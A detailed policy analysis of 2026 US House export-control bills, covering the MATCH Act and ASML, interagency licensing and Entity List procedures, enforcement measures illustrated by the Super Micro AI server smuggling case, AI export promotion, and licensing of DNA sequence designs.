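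The committee adopted a further Baumgartner amendment by voice vote, and Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, withdrew another. The House Foreign Affairs Committee summary lists both amendments but doesn't describe them. Baumgartner's next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from June and was meant for the annual defence bill. Some of its differences from the substitute may have come from the amendment adopted in April.

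The June text keeps the 240 days but requires officials to consult allies when they draw up the lists. It lets them send Congress the certification of allied compliance confidentially, which could help a government willing to restrict its companies but not to be seen doing so under American pressure. It also corrects a mistake in the substitute, which would have tested allies on whether they required licences for "all applicable items", without mentioning a destination. The June version limits the test to items going to key facilities.

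### The eight votes against

The committee approved the MATCH Act 36–8, and the split was not simply partisan. If the two 25–19 votes that day followed party lines, at least 11 Democrats supported the bill. The committee's summary doesn't name the opponents or give their reasons. Public objections have come mainly from companies and the Dutch government.

### Whether China could replace the tools

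In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast argued that "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. That is an exaggeration, since China makes large numbers of chips on machines it already owns, but it does depend heavily on foreign equipment for advanced ones. Stanciuc cites POLITICO's reporting that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. Chinese plants would be unlikely to spend so much on foreign machines if domestic ones were as good.

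FDD Action cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Weak chipmaking tools are one plausible cause of the gap, though chip design and memory also matter. The estimate is awkward for supporters because a gap growing that fast under current rules may mean the rules are working better than McCaul implied in his speech.

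ASML draws a different conclusion from China's dependence. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. A Chinese plant that can buy ASML's machines has little commercial reason to risk production on a worse domestic machine. If it can't buy them, the domestic toolmaker gains a customer and, just as important, experience in a working plant.

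Beijing was already paying for domestic tools before the bill, however, and would probably continue if Congress dropped it. The bill would also restrict Chinese toolmakers' access to foreign components, which could slow them even as demand for their products rose. The bill's effect therefore depends on how long China would take to replace both the machines and their components. If that took ten years, the Act could hold back Chinese AI chips for its full five-year term, but if it took three, ASML could lose much of its Chinese business while the chips were delayed only briefly.

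The longer deadline also gives Chinese plants more time to stockpile. They would know that sales might end after 240 days and could buy as many machines as possible before then. The bill requires officials to report on steps to prevent stockpiling, but only if they extend the deadline.

### Sales, lobbying and sovereignty

The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That would be most of ASML's Chinese business. The company's total sales last year were roughly €33 billion. The $9 billion figure is best treated as an upper limit, because ASML could still sell to existing foreign-owned plants in China, and the controls may not cover some older machines sold to ordinary Chinese chipmakers.

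American toolmakers have mixed interests in the MATCH Act because they would lose more sales in China, but so would their Japanese and Dutch competitors. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*, Moolenaar promised a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers". The substitute's clause on unilateral controls has the same aim.

The toolmakers were lobbying on export controls well before Baumgartner introduced the bill. Legis1, a political data service that draws on lobbying disclosures, reports that ASML's American subsidiary spent $70,000 a quarter in the second half of 2025. It also lists $60,000 a quarter for Applied Materials, $50,000 a quarter for KLA, and $280,000 over several quarters for Teradyne, which makes chip-testing equipment. These sums are small for large companies and may not cover all their lobbying. Anthropic,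 which supports tighter controls, reported $1.01 million in a single quarter, though that covered other subjects too. None of these figures shows how much was spent on the MATCH Act.

The Dutch government objects chiefly to American control over exports from the Netherlands. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO in November that each country should set its own export rules, and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government also cited the economic risk to ASML. Japan has a similar stake, because the bill would also put Tokyo Electron's and Nikon's exports under American control if Japan did not match the American rules.

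The Dutch could avoid American controls only by adopting equivalent ones. Supporters could answer that the Netherlands would be free to write its own rules within eight months, but the bill specifies what those rules must achieve. Washington has a better claim over the American parts in ASML's machines, since a country may attach conditions to its own exports. Its claim is weakest where a machine's only link to the United States is the software used to design one of its chips.

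The threat of American regulation could still help to produce an agreement, because a Dutch minister might find it easier to restrict ASML if the United States would otherwise do so itself. The threat could also make cooperation politically harder, because any new Dutch control would look like giving in to American pressure. The Senate bill describes an agreement supported by "positive incentives" as the best and most durable way to align the rules, but it offers no money or market access to make one more attractive. H.R. 6058, another bill in the package, relies on diplomacy alone.

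## Bills that change who decides on licences and the Entity List

The MATCH Act and the Model Theft Act both depend on the officials who decide on export licences and vote on Entity Listings. Seven other bills in the package would change how those officials work. Some would give the State, Defense and Energy departments more power over decisions that the Commerce Department now dominates, and others would press Commerce to work faster. All but H.R. 8036 passed the committee easily.

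### How a licence application moves, and where it stalls

An American company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad applies to BIS, which refers the application to State, Defense and Energy as needed. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose chair, a Commerce official, normally decides it after hearing the other departments. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to the department heads on the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. The assistant secretaries and the board both decide by majority vote.

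Under a 1995 executive order, reviewing a licence application should take no more than 90 days, although some steps, such as checks on the foreign buyer, don't count towards the limit. In a 2026 industry survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, 58 per cent of respondents reported reviews averaging over 180 days, and 31 per cent reported waits of over 300 days. The figures appear in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. In the same survey, 78 per cent said that processing times had risen significantly over the past year, though companies with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

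The survey figures don't show where applications get stuck. An application might be waiting for someone at BIS to read it, for another department, or only for a final signature. The two sponsors of H.R. 8289, the bill on delays, disagree about BIS. Meeks called the bureau under Trump "a picture of dysfunction and delays" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills*. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, praised its "innovative and groundbreaking efforts" to reduce regulatory burdens.

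The *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 8289, provides that Commerce "should" decide export licence applications within 90 days. That is weaker than Meeks's description of the bill, which he said "will require export license applications to be reviewed within 90 days". The executive order quoted in the bill's findings uses "shall", but the committee did not amend the bill. If Commerce missed the deadline, the applicant would not get a licence automatically. After 120 days, Commerce would have to explain the delay and ask for any information it still needed.

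The bill's reporting rules are more useful. Every quarter, Commerce would have to tell Congress how many applications were on hold without action, with another department or awaiting a signature, and give average and median processing times by country and product type. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would investigate the bottlenecks and publish the results within a year. Congress needs this information to choose a remedy. Other bills in the package would provide more BIS staff, but that won't help much if applications are waiting at the Pentagon.

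### Rival applicants and confused exporters

Delays can also distort competition. For example, BIS might let Nvidia sell a chip to a foreign cloud company while AMD's application to sell a similar chip to the same customer is still pending. The customer may then build its data centres around Nvidia's product before AMD gets an answer.

Issa's H.R. 8285, the *Protecting American Competition Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), addresses this problem. BIS would have to consider whether a licence would be the first for that product and buyer. If BIS granted it, BIS "should attempt" to deal promptly with rivals' applications to sell the same buyer the same or a similar item. BIS could still refuse AMD's application and would not have to delay Nvidia's, but it would have to report to Congress each year on first licences that it granted while rivals were waiting, and explain why.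 The bill does not require a market study, although its official title refers to a "competitive market review" of applications.

H.R. 8288, the *Strengthening Export Controls Compliance Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would help companies understand the rules. Its sponsors are Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Jefferson Shreve, an Indiana Republican. BIS had cancelled an annual conference and halted training seminars, according to *Bipartisan Amo, Shreve Bill Restores Support for U.S. Businesses* (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026). The bill would require BIS to hold the conference and to produce a plan every two years for helping exporters, especially small ones. BIS would also have to report how many companies asked for formal advice or for help in classifying a product, and how long it took to answer them.

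One of the bill's clauses would require BIS to share details of a major new rule's purpose and implementation with industry and the public before issuing it. That would help most exporters, but it could cause trouble for chip controls, which BIS has often brought in with little or no warning, partly because Chinese buyers would otherwise stockpile. The bill has no exception for such cases, but it also sets no minimum notice, so BIS could perhaps comply by holding a briefing shortly before publication.

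### A faster vote on the Entity List

Additions to the Entity List follow a different process. Any department on the End-User Review Committee can propose one by sending a proposal to the chair, a Commerce official. Under BIS rules, the members must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless they all agree to wait. A majority can add a party to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

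H.R. 8169, sponsored by Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, would start the existing 30-day voting period earlier, when a department submits its proposal, and let the department send the proposal directly to all the members. Commerce could then no longer delay a vote by holding on to the proposal. In material on an earlier version of the bill, Wagner's office called the existing system "too slow and cumbersome" to keep sensitive technology from Chinese companies. Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Advances Bills on Gun Export Controls, Entity List* (2024) reported that McCaul, who then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the other departments to have a "fair say in these decisions".

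The House passed that earlier version on 9 September 2024, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 7151*, but it did not get past the Senate Banking Committee.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the Defense Department proposes listing an AI lab in Hangzhou because of its work for the Chinese military. State and Energy agree, Commerce objects, and the Treasury takes no part. The right-hand column follows Wagner's original text, the *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The committee approved a substitute from Mast, so some details, including those on licence terms and appeals, may have changed.

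| Step | Today | Under H.R. 8169 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Defense sends it to the Commerce chair, who circulates it | Defense sends it to the whole committee |
| Deadline for a vote | 30 days after the chair circulates it | 31 March, or 15 April if the chair and Defense agree that they need more information |
| Result | Three votes to one for listing | Three votes to one for listing |
| Licence terms | The committee chooses them | Presumption of denial for all US-controlled items, unless most of the departments that voted for listing agree to other terms |
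| Appeal by Commerce | To the assistant secretaries, the department heads and then the president | Unclear |
| Publication | No deadline | No deadline |

The members could unanimously postpone the vote for longer, as in the current system. The bill would also bar the chair from overriding the result.

The rule on licence terms could affect how departments vote. Only departments that had voted to list the Hangzhou lab could relax the presumption of denial, so Commerce would lose its say over the terms by voting no. If it expected to be outvoted, it might vote yes so it could argue for an exception, perhaps for harmless consumer goods. The recorded vote would then overstate how much the departments agreed.

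It is unclear whether Commerce could appeal listing votes. Wagner's text preserves the procedures in Part 750 of the export regulations, which cover licence applications, while appeals against listing votes come under Part 744. A court or the White House might decide that Commerce could still appeal, but Congress could avoid the question by citing Part 744.

The bill would also apply the 30-day deadline to removals, but it does not state how many votes a removal needs. If a simple majority were enough, the Hangzhou lab could get off the list more easily than it can today. The government could then more easily offer removal in return for better behaviour, but lobbying for removal would also be more likely to succeed.

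Wagner's text would not force the government to act on the vote. The chair would notify another Commerce official, who "may implement" the decision but would have no deadline for doing so. DeepSeek's proposed listing stalled at this stage. A publication deadline, with a written explanation to Congress if the president wanted to miss it, would deal with that problem better than a faster vote.

### Private letters and the presumption of denial

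BIS can also restrict exports by sending a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular product, customer or use, without listing anyone or changing a public rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS used such a letter to require Nvidia to get licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. It did not publish general rules on such chips until October.

The letters are quick, but a company that receives one may lose sales to a competitor that does not. McCaul complained about this at the markup, and added that BIS was making national security decisions without hearing from State or Defense. He said his bill, H.R. 8284, would force "shadow regulations into daylight", according to remarks published by his office.

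Under both the original *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and McCaul's June version for the defence bill, BIS could still decide alone to send a letter. The ordinary interagency process would apply to licences that companies seek because of a letter, and State, Defense and Energy would be consulted only when Commerce published the restriction. FDD Action's *Support Export Control Legislation at HFAC Markup* (2026) described the bill as going further and sending the letters themselves through interagency review.

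A more serious gap is that the 60-day deadline for publication may never start. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, have introduced the bill in the Senate. *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Cramer's office, describes letters as ending within 60 days unless BIS publishes the restriction. In the House text, the 60 days begin when Commerce issues a licence or other authorization under the letter, not when it sends the letter. If BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence and then refused every application, the 60 days would never begin, so the strictest letters could stay private indefinitely. Counting from the date of the letter would fix this.

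H.R. 8284 also addresses the presumption of denial but does not define it. Commerce would have 90 days to publish the "standards and factors" that licensing officers should consider, and would show them to Congress a week before publication. McCaul's original bill required Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy about them. The House's June text omits this requirement, although McCaul had promised those departments "permanent, formal seats at the table". He amended the bill in committee in April, so the requirement may have been removed then.

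The factors could matter more than anything else in the bill because they would guide decisions on parties listed under H.R. 8169 and on much of the equipment covered by the MATCH Act. Both bills would be much weaker than they look if the factors allowed, for example, a sale whenever the buyer promised civilian use, while very strict factors would make a presumption of denial close to a ban.

The June text also makes milder changes to BIS's technical advisory committees than the original bill did. McCaul had complained that the committees consisted solely of people from industry. His original bill would have divided the seats on each committee equally among industry specialists, national security experts and academics. The June text requires all three groups but sets no shares, so industry could keep a large majority. It also drops the requirement to send Congress the minutes of every meeting.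 The committees would still have to meet at least every 120 days and send Congress an annual assessment.

Finally, Commerce would have to review a January 2025 rule meant to stop restricted Chinese companies from ordering advanced AI chips through foreign contract manufacturers. It would report to Congress within 120 days. The original bill called for regular reviews, but the June text requires only one.

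### Outvoting Commerce

Two more bills would change what happens when the departments disagree. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, sponsored H.R. 7962, the *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Existing law lets the Operating Committee settle licence disputes by majority vote when they concern jet-engine hot sections, commercial communications satellites, or emerging and foundational technology. The bill would make a vote compulsory in those cases and in disputes involving Russia or countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo, including China.

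If Defense and Energy wanted to refuse a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company, and Commerce and State wanted to grant it, the committee would be tied and the Commerce chair would decide. If State sided with Defense and Energy, Commerce would lose. Commerce would therefore need one ally in such cases, whereas now the chair can usually decide alone. A majority could also approve a sale that Commerce wanted to block. The House passed a similar bill in March 2024 under a fast procedure normally used for measures with little opposition (Congressional Record, *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, 2024).

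H.R. 8036, by Jim Baird, an Indiana Republican, goes further by changing how the rules themselves are made. Commerce now writes them after consulting the other departments. Under the *Interagency Coordination in Export Controls Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), State, Defense or Energy could send a proposed rule to the Export Administration Review Board. The board would have 30 days to vote, which could be extended by 30 days if a member needed more information and the proposing department agreed. If a simple majority approved the proposal, Commerce would have to begin making the rule.

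Commerce is one of four voting departments on the board, so the other three could force it to start work on a rule it opposed. But Commerce would still draft the rule, and Baird's bill sets no date for finishing it. A reluctant secretary could spend a year on consultation or write broad exceptions into it.

The bill would also give the State Department 30 days to study China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. State would have to consider whether any entity in China can count as "a purely civilian entity" for export controls. If it concluded that none can, officials would have a strong argument for treating every Chinese buyer as a possible military supplier. State would then have to consider proposing changes, and the board would vote on any it proposed.

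Under the House's text of Baird's June version, the departments' power to propose rules would end after three years. That version also adds a review of which countries' controls are similar enough to American ones to qualify for a licensing exemption. FDD Action mentioned the review the day before the markup, so it was probably in the substitute the committee approved. The three-year limit may have been added later.

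### Why Baird's bill divided the committee

The 25–19 vote on H.R. 8036 probably split along party lines, with Democrats opposed, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not name the members on each side. Rep. Jim Baird argued for the bill by saying that export controls affect defence, diplomacy and energy as well as trade, and that China uses American civilian technology for military purposes, according to his office's *Congressman Baird’s Legislation to Increase Interagency Collaboration on Export Decisions*.

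Meeks's statement after the markup is the best available indication of the Democrats' reasons, although it does not mention H.R. 8036. Meeks objected that the committee had taken up technically complex bills without public testimony from officials such as Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Meeks argued that Congress had created the bureau "to coordinate between four U.S. government agencies" and turn their expertise into policy. Baird's bill would let three of those agencies overrule BIS.

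This cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody voted against H.R. 8169 or H.R. 7962, which would also help other departments outvote Commerce. Scale may explain the difference, since a vote under Wagner's bill concerns one foreign party and a vote under McCormick's concerns a disputed licence, while a new rule can affect every exporter in an industry. Meeks also worried about American companies losing business to foreign competitors. A member with that concern might accept more votes on individual cases but still want Commerce, the department closest to exporters, to control the rules.

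Baird's supporters can reply that this closeness is the problem. FDD Action argued that direct proposals would let the government respond faster to foreign threats, and Commerce has less reason than the Pentagon to rush a rule that will reduce American companies' sales. But all four department heads serve the same president. If the president wants calm relations with Beijing, three of them are unlikely to vote for a rule that would disrupt those relations. Baird's bill would make the most difference when the president has no firm view and Commerce is the only obstacle.

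## Bills on catching and punishing export violations

Six bills in the package target people who never apply for an export licence, whom better licensing does little to stop. The bills would raise fines, allow more time to bring cases, pay informants, and give BIS more officers and specialists and better computers.

Prosecutors had given an example of the problem a month before the markup, when they unsealed an indictment on 19 March 2026 over about $2.5 billion of AI servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company.

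### The Super Micro case

The three defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives at a south-east Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, although nobody had a licence for this.

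Company-1 spent the $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but they gave no total for the scheme in their announcement.

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. The group filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers for the auditors to see. One auditor never looked at them in person and was instead "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's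 expense, according to the indictment as quoted by KEYT, a California television station.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to inspect the servers itself. Sun and a broker prepared some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

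It isn't publicly clear whether investigators discovered the scheme through a tip, an inspection or something else. The Department of Justice credits the FBI, BIS and its own national security lawyers with the investigation but doesn't say how it began. This matters for judging the bills because each one would strengthen a different way of finding violations.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the trial will begin in March 2027 instead of November 2026.

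Super Micro is not a defendant. In August it announced that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding warrants some caution. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that an earlier internal inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. Prosecutors say the smuggling was already under way by then.

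Other cases have been similar but smaller. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) describes a December 2025 indictment over $160 million of Nvidia chips. About a week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of servers to China.

### Higher fines

Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, sponsored H.R. 5853, which would raise the maximum civil fine for breaking export rules. The statutory maximum is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS adjusts the flat figure for inflation every year, as the bill-tracking site Legilist notes, and by 2025 it had reached about $374,000. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5853* (2025) would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value.

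For a $50,000 shipment, the maximum fine would rise from about $374,000 to $1.2 million. The flat figure applies because twice the shipment's value is only $100,000. For a $10 million shipment, the maximum would rise from $20 million to $40 million.

The maximum fine would therefore roughly triple for the small shipment but only double for the large one. That is slightly odd for a bill about smuggling, since racks of AI servers are expensive and would fall under the smaller increase. A small exporter that misclassifies a cheap part would face the largest percentage increase, and BIS can impose civil fines for honest mistakes. It usually settles such cases for far less than the maximum, but the bill doesn't require it to.

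A higher cap helps only where BIS wants to fine a company more than the law allows. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion of hard drives, although the cap would have allowed about $2.2 billion. But in February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment shipped to SMIC, the legal maximum of twice the goods' value. Self's bill would have raised that maximum to about $504 million.

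The new caps would apply only to violations committed after the bill became law, so they could not increase any fine over the Super Micro shipments. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Andy Kim have a Senate counterpart, the *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*.

### Ten years to bring a case

The government currently has five years to bring a case over an export violation. H.R. 8202, sponsored by Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, would extend that to ten years for both civil and criminal cases. If someone shipped a server illegally on 1 May 2025, BIS would have until 1 May 2035 to seek a fine, instead of 1 May 2030. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026) would let BIS meet the civil deadline by issuing a charging letter, its formal accusation. Prosecutors would have ten years from the latest violation in the indictment.

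Congress made the same change for sanctions violations in April 2024, so the bill would align two closely related sets of rules. The bill does not specify whether the longer limit covers past conduct. In *Not So Fast*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins did not expect the sanctions law to revive claims that had already expired, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. By the same reasoning, prosecutors probably could not use H.R. 8202 to charge someone over a single shipment in 2020, but they might gain five more years to bring charges over one in 2023.

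BIS rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years, and the bill doesn't change that, so an exporter could lawfully have thrown away the documents by the time BIS brought a case in the eighth year. BIS could extend the requirement itself, as the Treasury did for sanctions records in 2025.

The extra time would help when evidence surfaces late, for example if a Chinese company's old purchase records leaked. It would not have mattered in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors charged about two and a half years after the scheme allegedly began. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *ECRA Statute of Limitations Extension* (2026) in August.

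### Paying people to report violations

Smuggling on the scale alleged at Super Micro involves many people, including warehouse workers, shipping clerks and accountants. H.R. 6322, sponsored by Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, would give them a reason to report it. The leaders of both parties on the House's China committee support the bill, according to *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., 2025).

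Under the version Kean proposed for the defence bill in June, Commerce would have to pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of whatever the government collected if their information led to a fine above $1 million. If a warehouse worker's report led to the current maximum fine of $20 million on a $10 million shipment, and the violator paid in full, the worker would get between $2 million and $6 million. Self's higher cap on fines would double that range, to between $4 million and $12 million.

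Kean's bill evidently follows the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Since 2011 the SEC has awarded informants more than $2 billion, including nearly $279 million to one person in 2023. The Senate passed its own export bill, the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, on 20 May 2026. Its terms are weaker than Kean's in one respect and broader in another.

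| | Kean's June text | Senate bill | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of case | Fine above $1 million | None | Sanctions above $1 million |
| Must the agency pay? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Award | 10–30 per cent of the fine collected | 10–30 per cent of the fine collected | 10–30 per cent of sanctions collected |

Kean's guarantee is probably worth more than the Senate's wider eligibility, because informants who risk their careers need to know they will be paid. The SEC bases its awards on the illegal profits that violators give up as well as on their fines, but both export bills count only fines. Smuggling cases often end in prison terms and forfeited property. If a case ended that way and BIS collected no fine, the person who exposed the smugglers might get nothing.

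The eligibility rules suit this kind of smuggling well, since informants don't have to be American and an employee in Taiwan or Malaysia could qualify. Informants can report anonymously, though Commerce may ask for their names before it pays them. Employees whose companies punish them for reporting can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

Compliance officers and internal auditors generally cannot collect awards, which stops them from selling information they are paid to report to their employers. They can collect if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. A compliance officer whose holds were repeatedly lifted might well meet the first condition.

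The programme would also add to Commerce's workload. The department would have 60 days to decide whether each report was credible and would have to open an investigation into each one that was. The bill sets up a fund, financed by fines, that could help pay for this work, but the fund would hold little money until the first cases ended.

### Officers, specialists and computers

BIS has 11 export control officers stationed abroad, who visit foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. H.R. 4505, sponsored by Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, would raise the minimum to 30. Huizenga says the 11 officers are responsible for in-person checks on "tens of thousands of transactions" a year (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

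The officers clearly can't check every transaction in person. Even 20,000 transactions would come to about 1,800 per officer, or seven every working day. With 30 officers, each would have about 670, or nearly three a day, before allowing for travel. BIS would still have to choose a small sample, so it would need good information about which buyers to visit.

The other two bills could help with that. H.R. 7003, sponsored by Jefferson Shreve, would let BIS hire chip engineers, AI researchers and cybersecurity analysts outside the normal civil service rules and at competitive pay. An engineer who knows how much electricity and space a cluster of servers needs could question an order like Company-1's before anyone visited a warehouse. H.R. 4920, sponsored by Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, would modernize BIS's computer systems. FDD Action, which supports both bills, expects better data analysis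 to help BIS spot shell companies and illicit trade. That analysis would depend heavily on reliable data, and the false leases in the Super Micro case were designed to make the figures look consistent.

Enforcement costs money, and Kamlager-Dove's office reports that BIS received a 23 per cent budget increase this year. That raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to about $235 million, which covers licensing, rule-making and enforcement together. The new total is less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025. Kamlager-Dove also points out that the bureau's licensing workload has doubled since 2010, which suggests general strain but does not show how stretched its investigators are.

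The House Foreign Affairs Committee's votes suggest that cost was a concern, although the committee did not record members' reasons. A few members voted against each of the three bills on staff and computers, while nobody opposed higher fines or the ten-year limit, both of which cost the government almost nothing.

### Whether fines or staff matter more

In theory, higher fines and better detection can deter a smuggler equally well. If BIS caught one in twenty illegal $10 million shipments and always imposed the maximum fine, the average fine across all those shipments would be $1 million now and $2 million under Self's bill. BIS could also reach the $2 million average under the current cap by catching one in ten.

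Detection seems to be the bigger constraint. The defendants in the Super Micro case already faced up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export law, and Sun took part anyway. A larger civil fine would add little to that threat, and BIS might never collect one from a pass-through company abroad. Catching a scheme early also keeps later shipments out of China, which a fine imposed years later cannot do. FDD concluded from the case that industry had failed to police itself and urged Congress to give BIS more resources, citing reported staff shortages.

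Fines matter more for large manufacturers, which have assets in the United States and plan to stay in business there. These companies decide how much to spend on checking their customers and whether a sales executive can overrule the compliance department. A possible fine of four times the value of a sale would strengthen the compliance department's position.

More officers would not be enough if they could be fooled as easily as Sun apparently expected, since boxes with the right serial numbers prove very little. Inspectors could ask for servers to be switched on or test a random sample, but both take longer and require technical skill, which makes Shreve's bill a useful companion to Kamlager-Dove's. The Chip Security Act, a separate bill, would instead have companies check the location of chips electronically.

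## Bills on AI exports, DNA data, Chinese-owned subsidiaries and allied coordination

Smugglers often get AI servers through companies in countries where American firms are allowed to sell them. The Foreign Affairs Committee wants to stop the smuggling and increase legitimate sales to those countries.

### Selling American AI to partners

The *Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (2026), H.R. 6996, would require the Commerce Department to promote American AI to "allies and partners". Its sponsor is Randy Fine, a Florida Republican. The "full AI stack" covers computing hardware, data centres, cloud services, trained models and the technical standards they use.

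The administration already has such a programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, and offered the chosen groups diplomatic help and access to federal loans and guarantees. Fine's bill would put a similar programme into law, so a later president could not end it by order. It would add a hotline for companies that meet foreign trade barriers and a diplomatic strategy for removing them, but it would not add financing.

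Under the June version that Fine proposed for the defence bill, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, a group could apply only if its members had formed it solely to take part in the bill's programme. Groups formed for Trump's programme might therefore have to form again, unless Commerce treated the two programmes as one.

The bill does not define "partners". Commerce would have to "work with" foreign buyers to prevent China and other adversaries from accessing the technology, including remotely, and report to Congress on the measures. But the bill gives Commerce no new power to block a sale to a careless buyer, so Commerce would still depend on ordinary export licensing.

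Commerce would also publish figures every six months for five years on how widely the world uses American AI, including the American-designed share of all installed AI chips and the share of tokens that American models process. Because the figures include China, the American share would rise if Nvidia sold more chips to Chinese companies, even though the bill aims to increase sales to allies. But Commerce would also have to estimate every country's total AI computing capacity, which would help Congress judge whether the controls on China are working.

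### Licences for DNA and RNA designs

Biotechnology companies often design DNA or RNA on a computer and send the file to an outside laboratory, sometimes in China, which makes the molecule. H.R. 6624, led by Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would require companies to get an export licence before sending such files to China. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has a counterpart bill in the Senate.

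The U.S. House of Representatives' *Biological Intellectual Property Protection Act of 2025* (2025) covers any digital sequence of synthetic DNA or RNA "designed by humans or artificial intelligence systems". A sequence lists the molecule's chemical letters in order, with any modifications. Companies would need a licence to send such a sequence to a government body, company or person in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to a foreign company that any of them owns or controls. Commerce could approve routine requests because the bill does not require it to presume denial.

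The bill would not cover a patient's own genetic data, because it is not a design, but other rules already do. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has prohibited many transactions that would give China bulk human genetic data, with a threshold as low as 100 Americans, even if the company has removed their names, according to Mayer Brown's *Biotechnology and National Security* (2026).

Davidson's original draft had one exception, for published research and other information that export rules don't cover. The June House text has five exceptions. The table applies both versions to a Boston company that has designed an RNA vaccine.

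| What the company does | December 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the new design to a Shanghai laboratory to have it made | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Sends the design to China's drug regulator to get approval for a trial | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Sends the design to a Chinese hospital that is running the trial | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Shows the design to a Chinese employee in Boston | Licence probably needed | Exempt |
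| Sends designs under a contract that predates the law | Licence needed | Exempt until January 2029 |
| Sends a sequence that a journal has already published | Exempt | Exempt |

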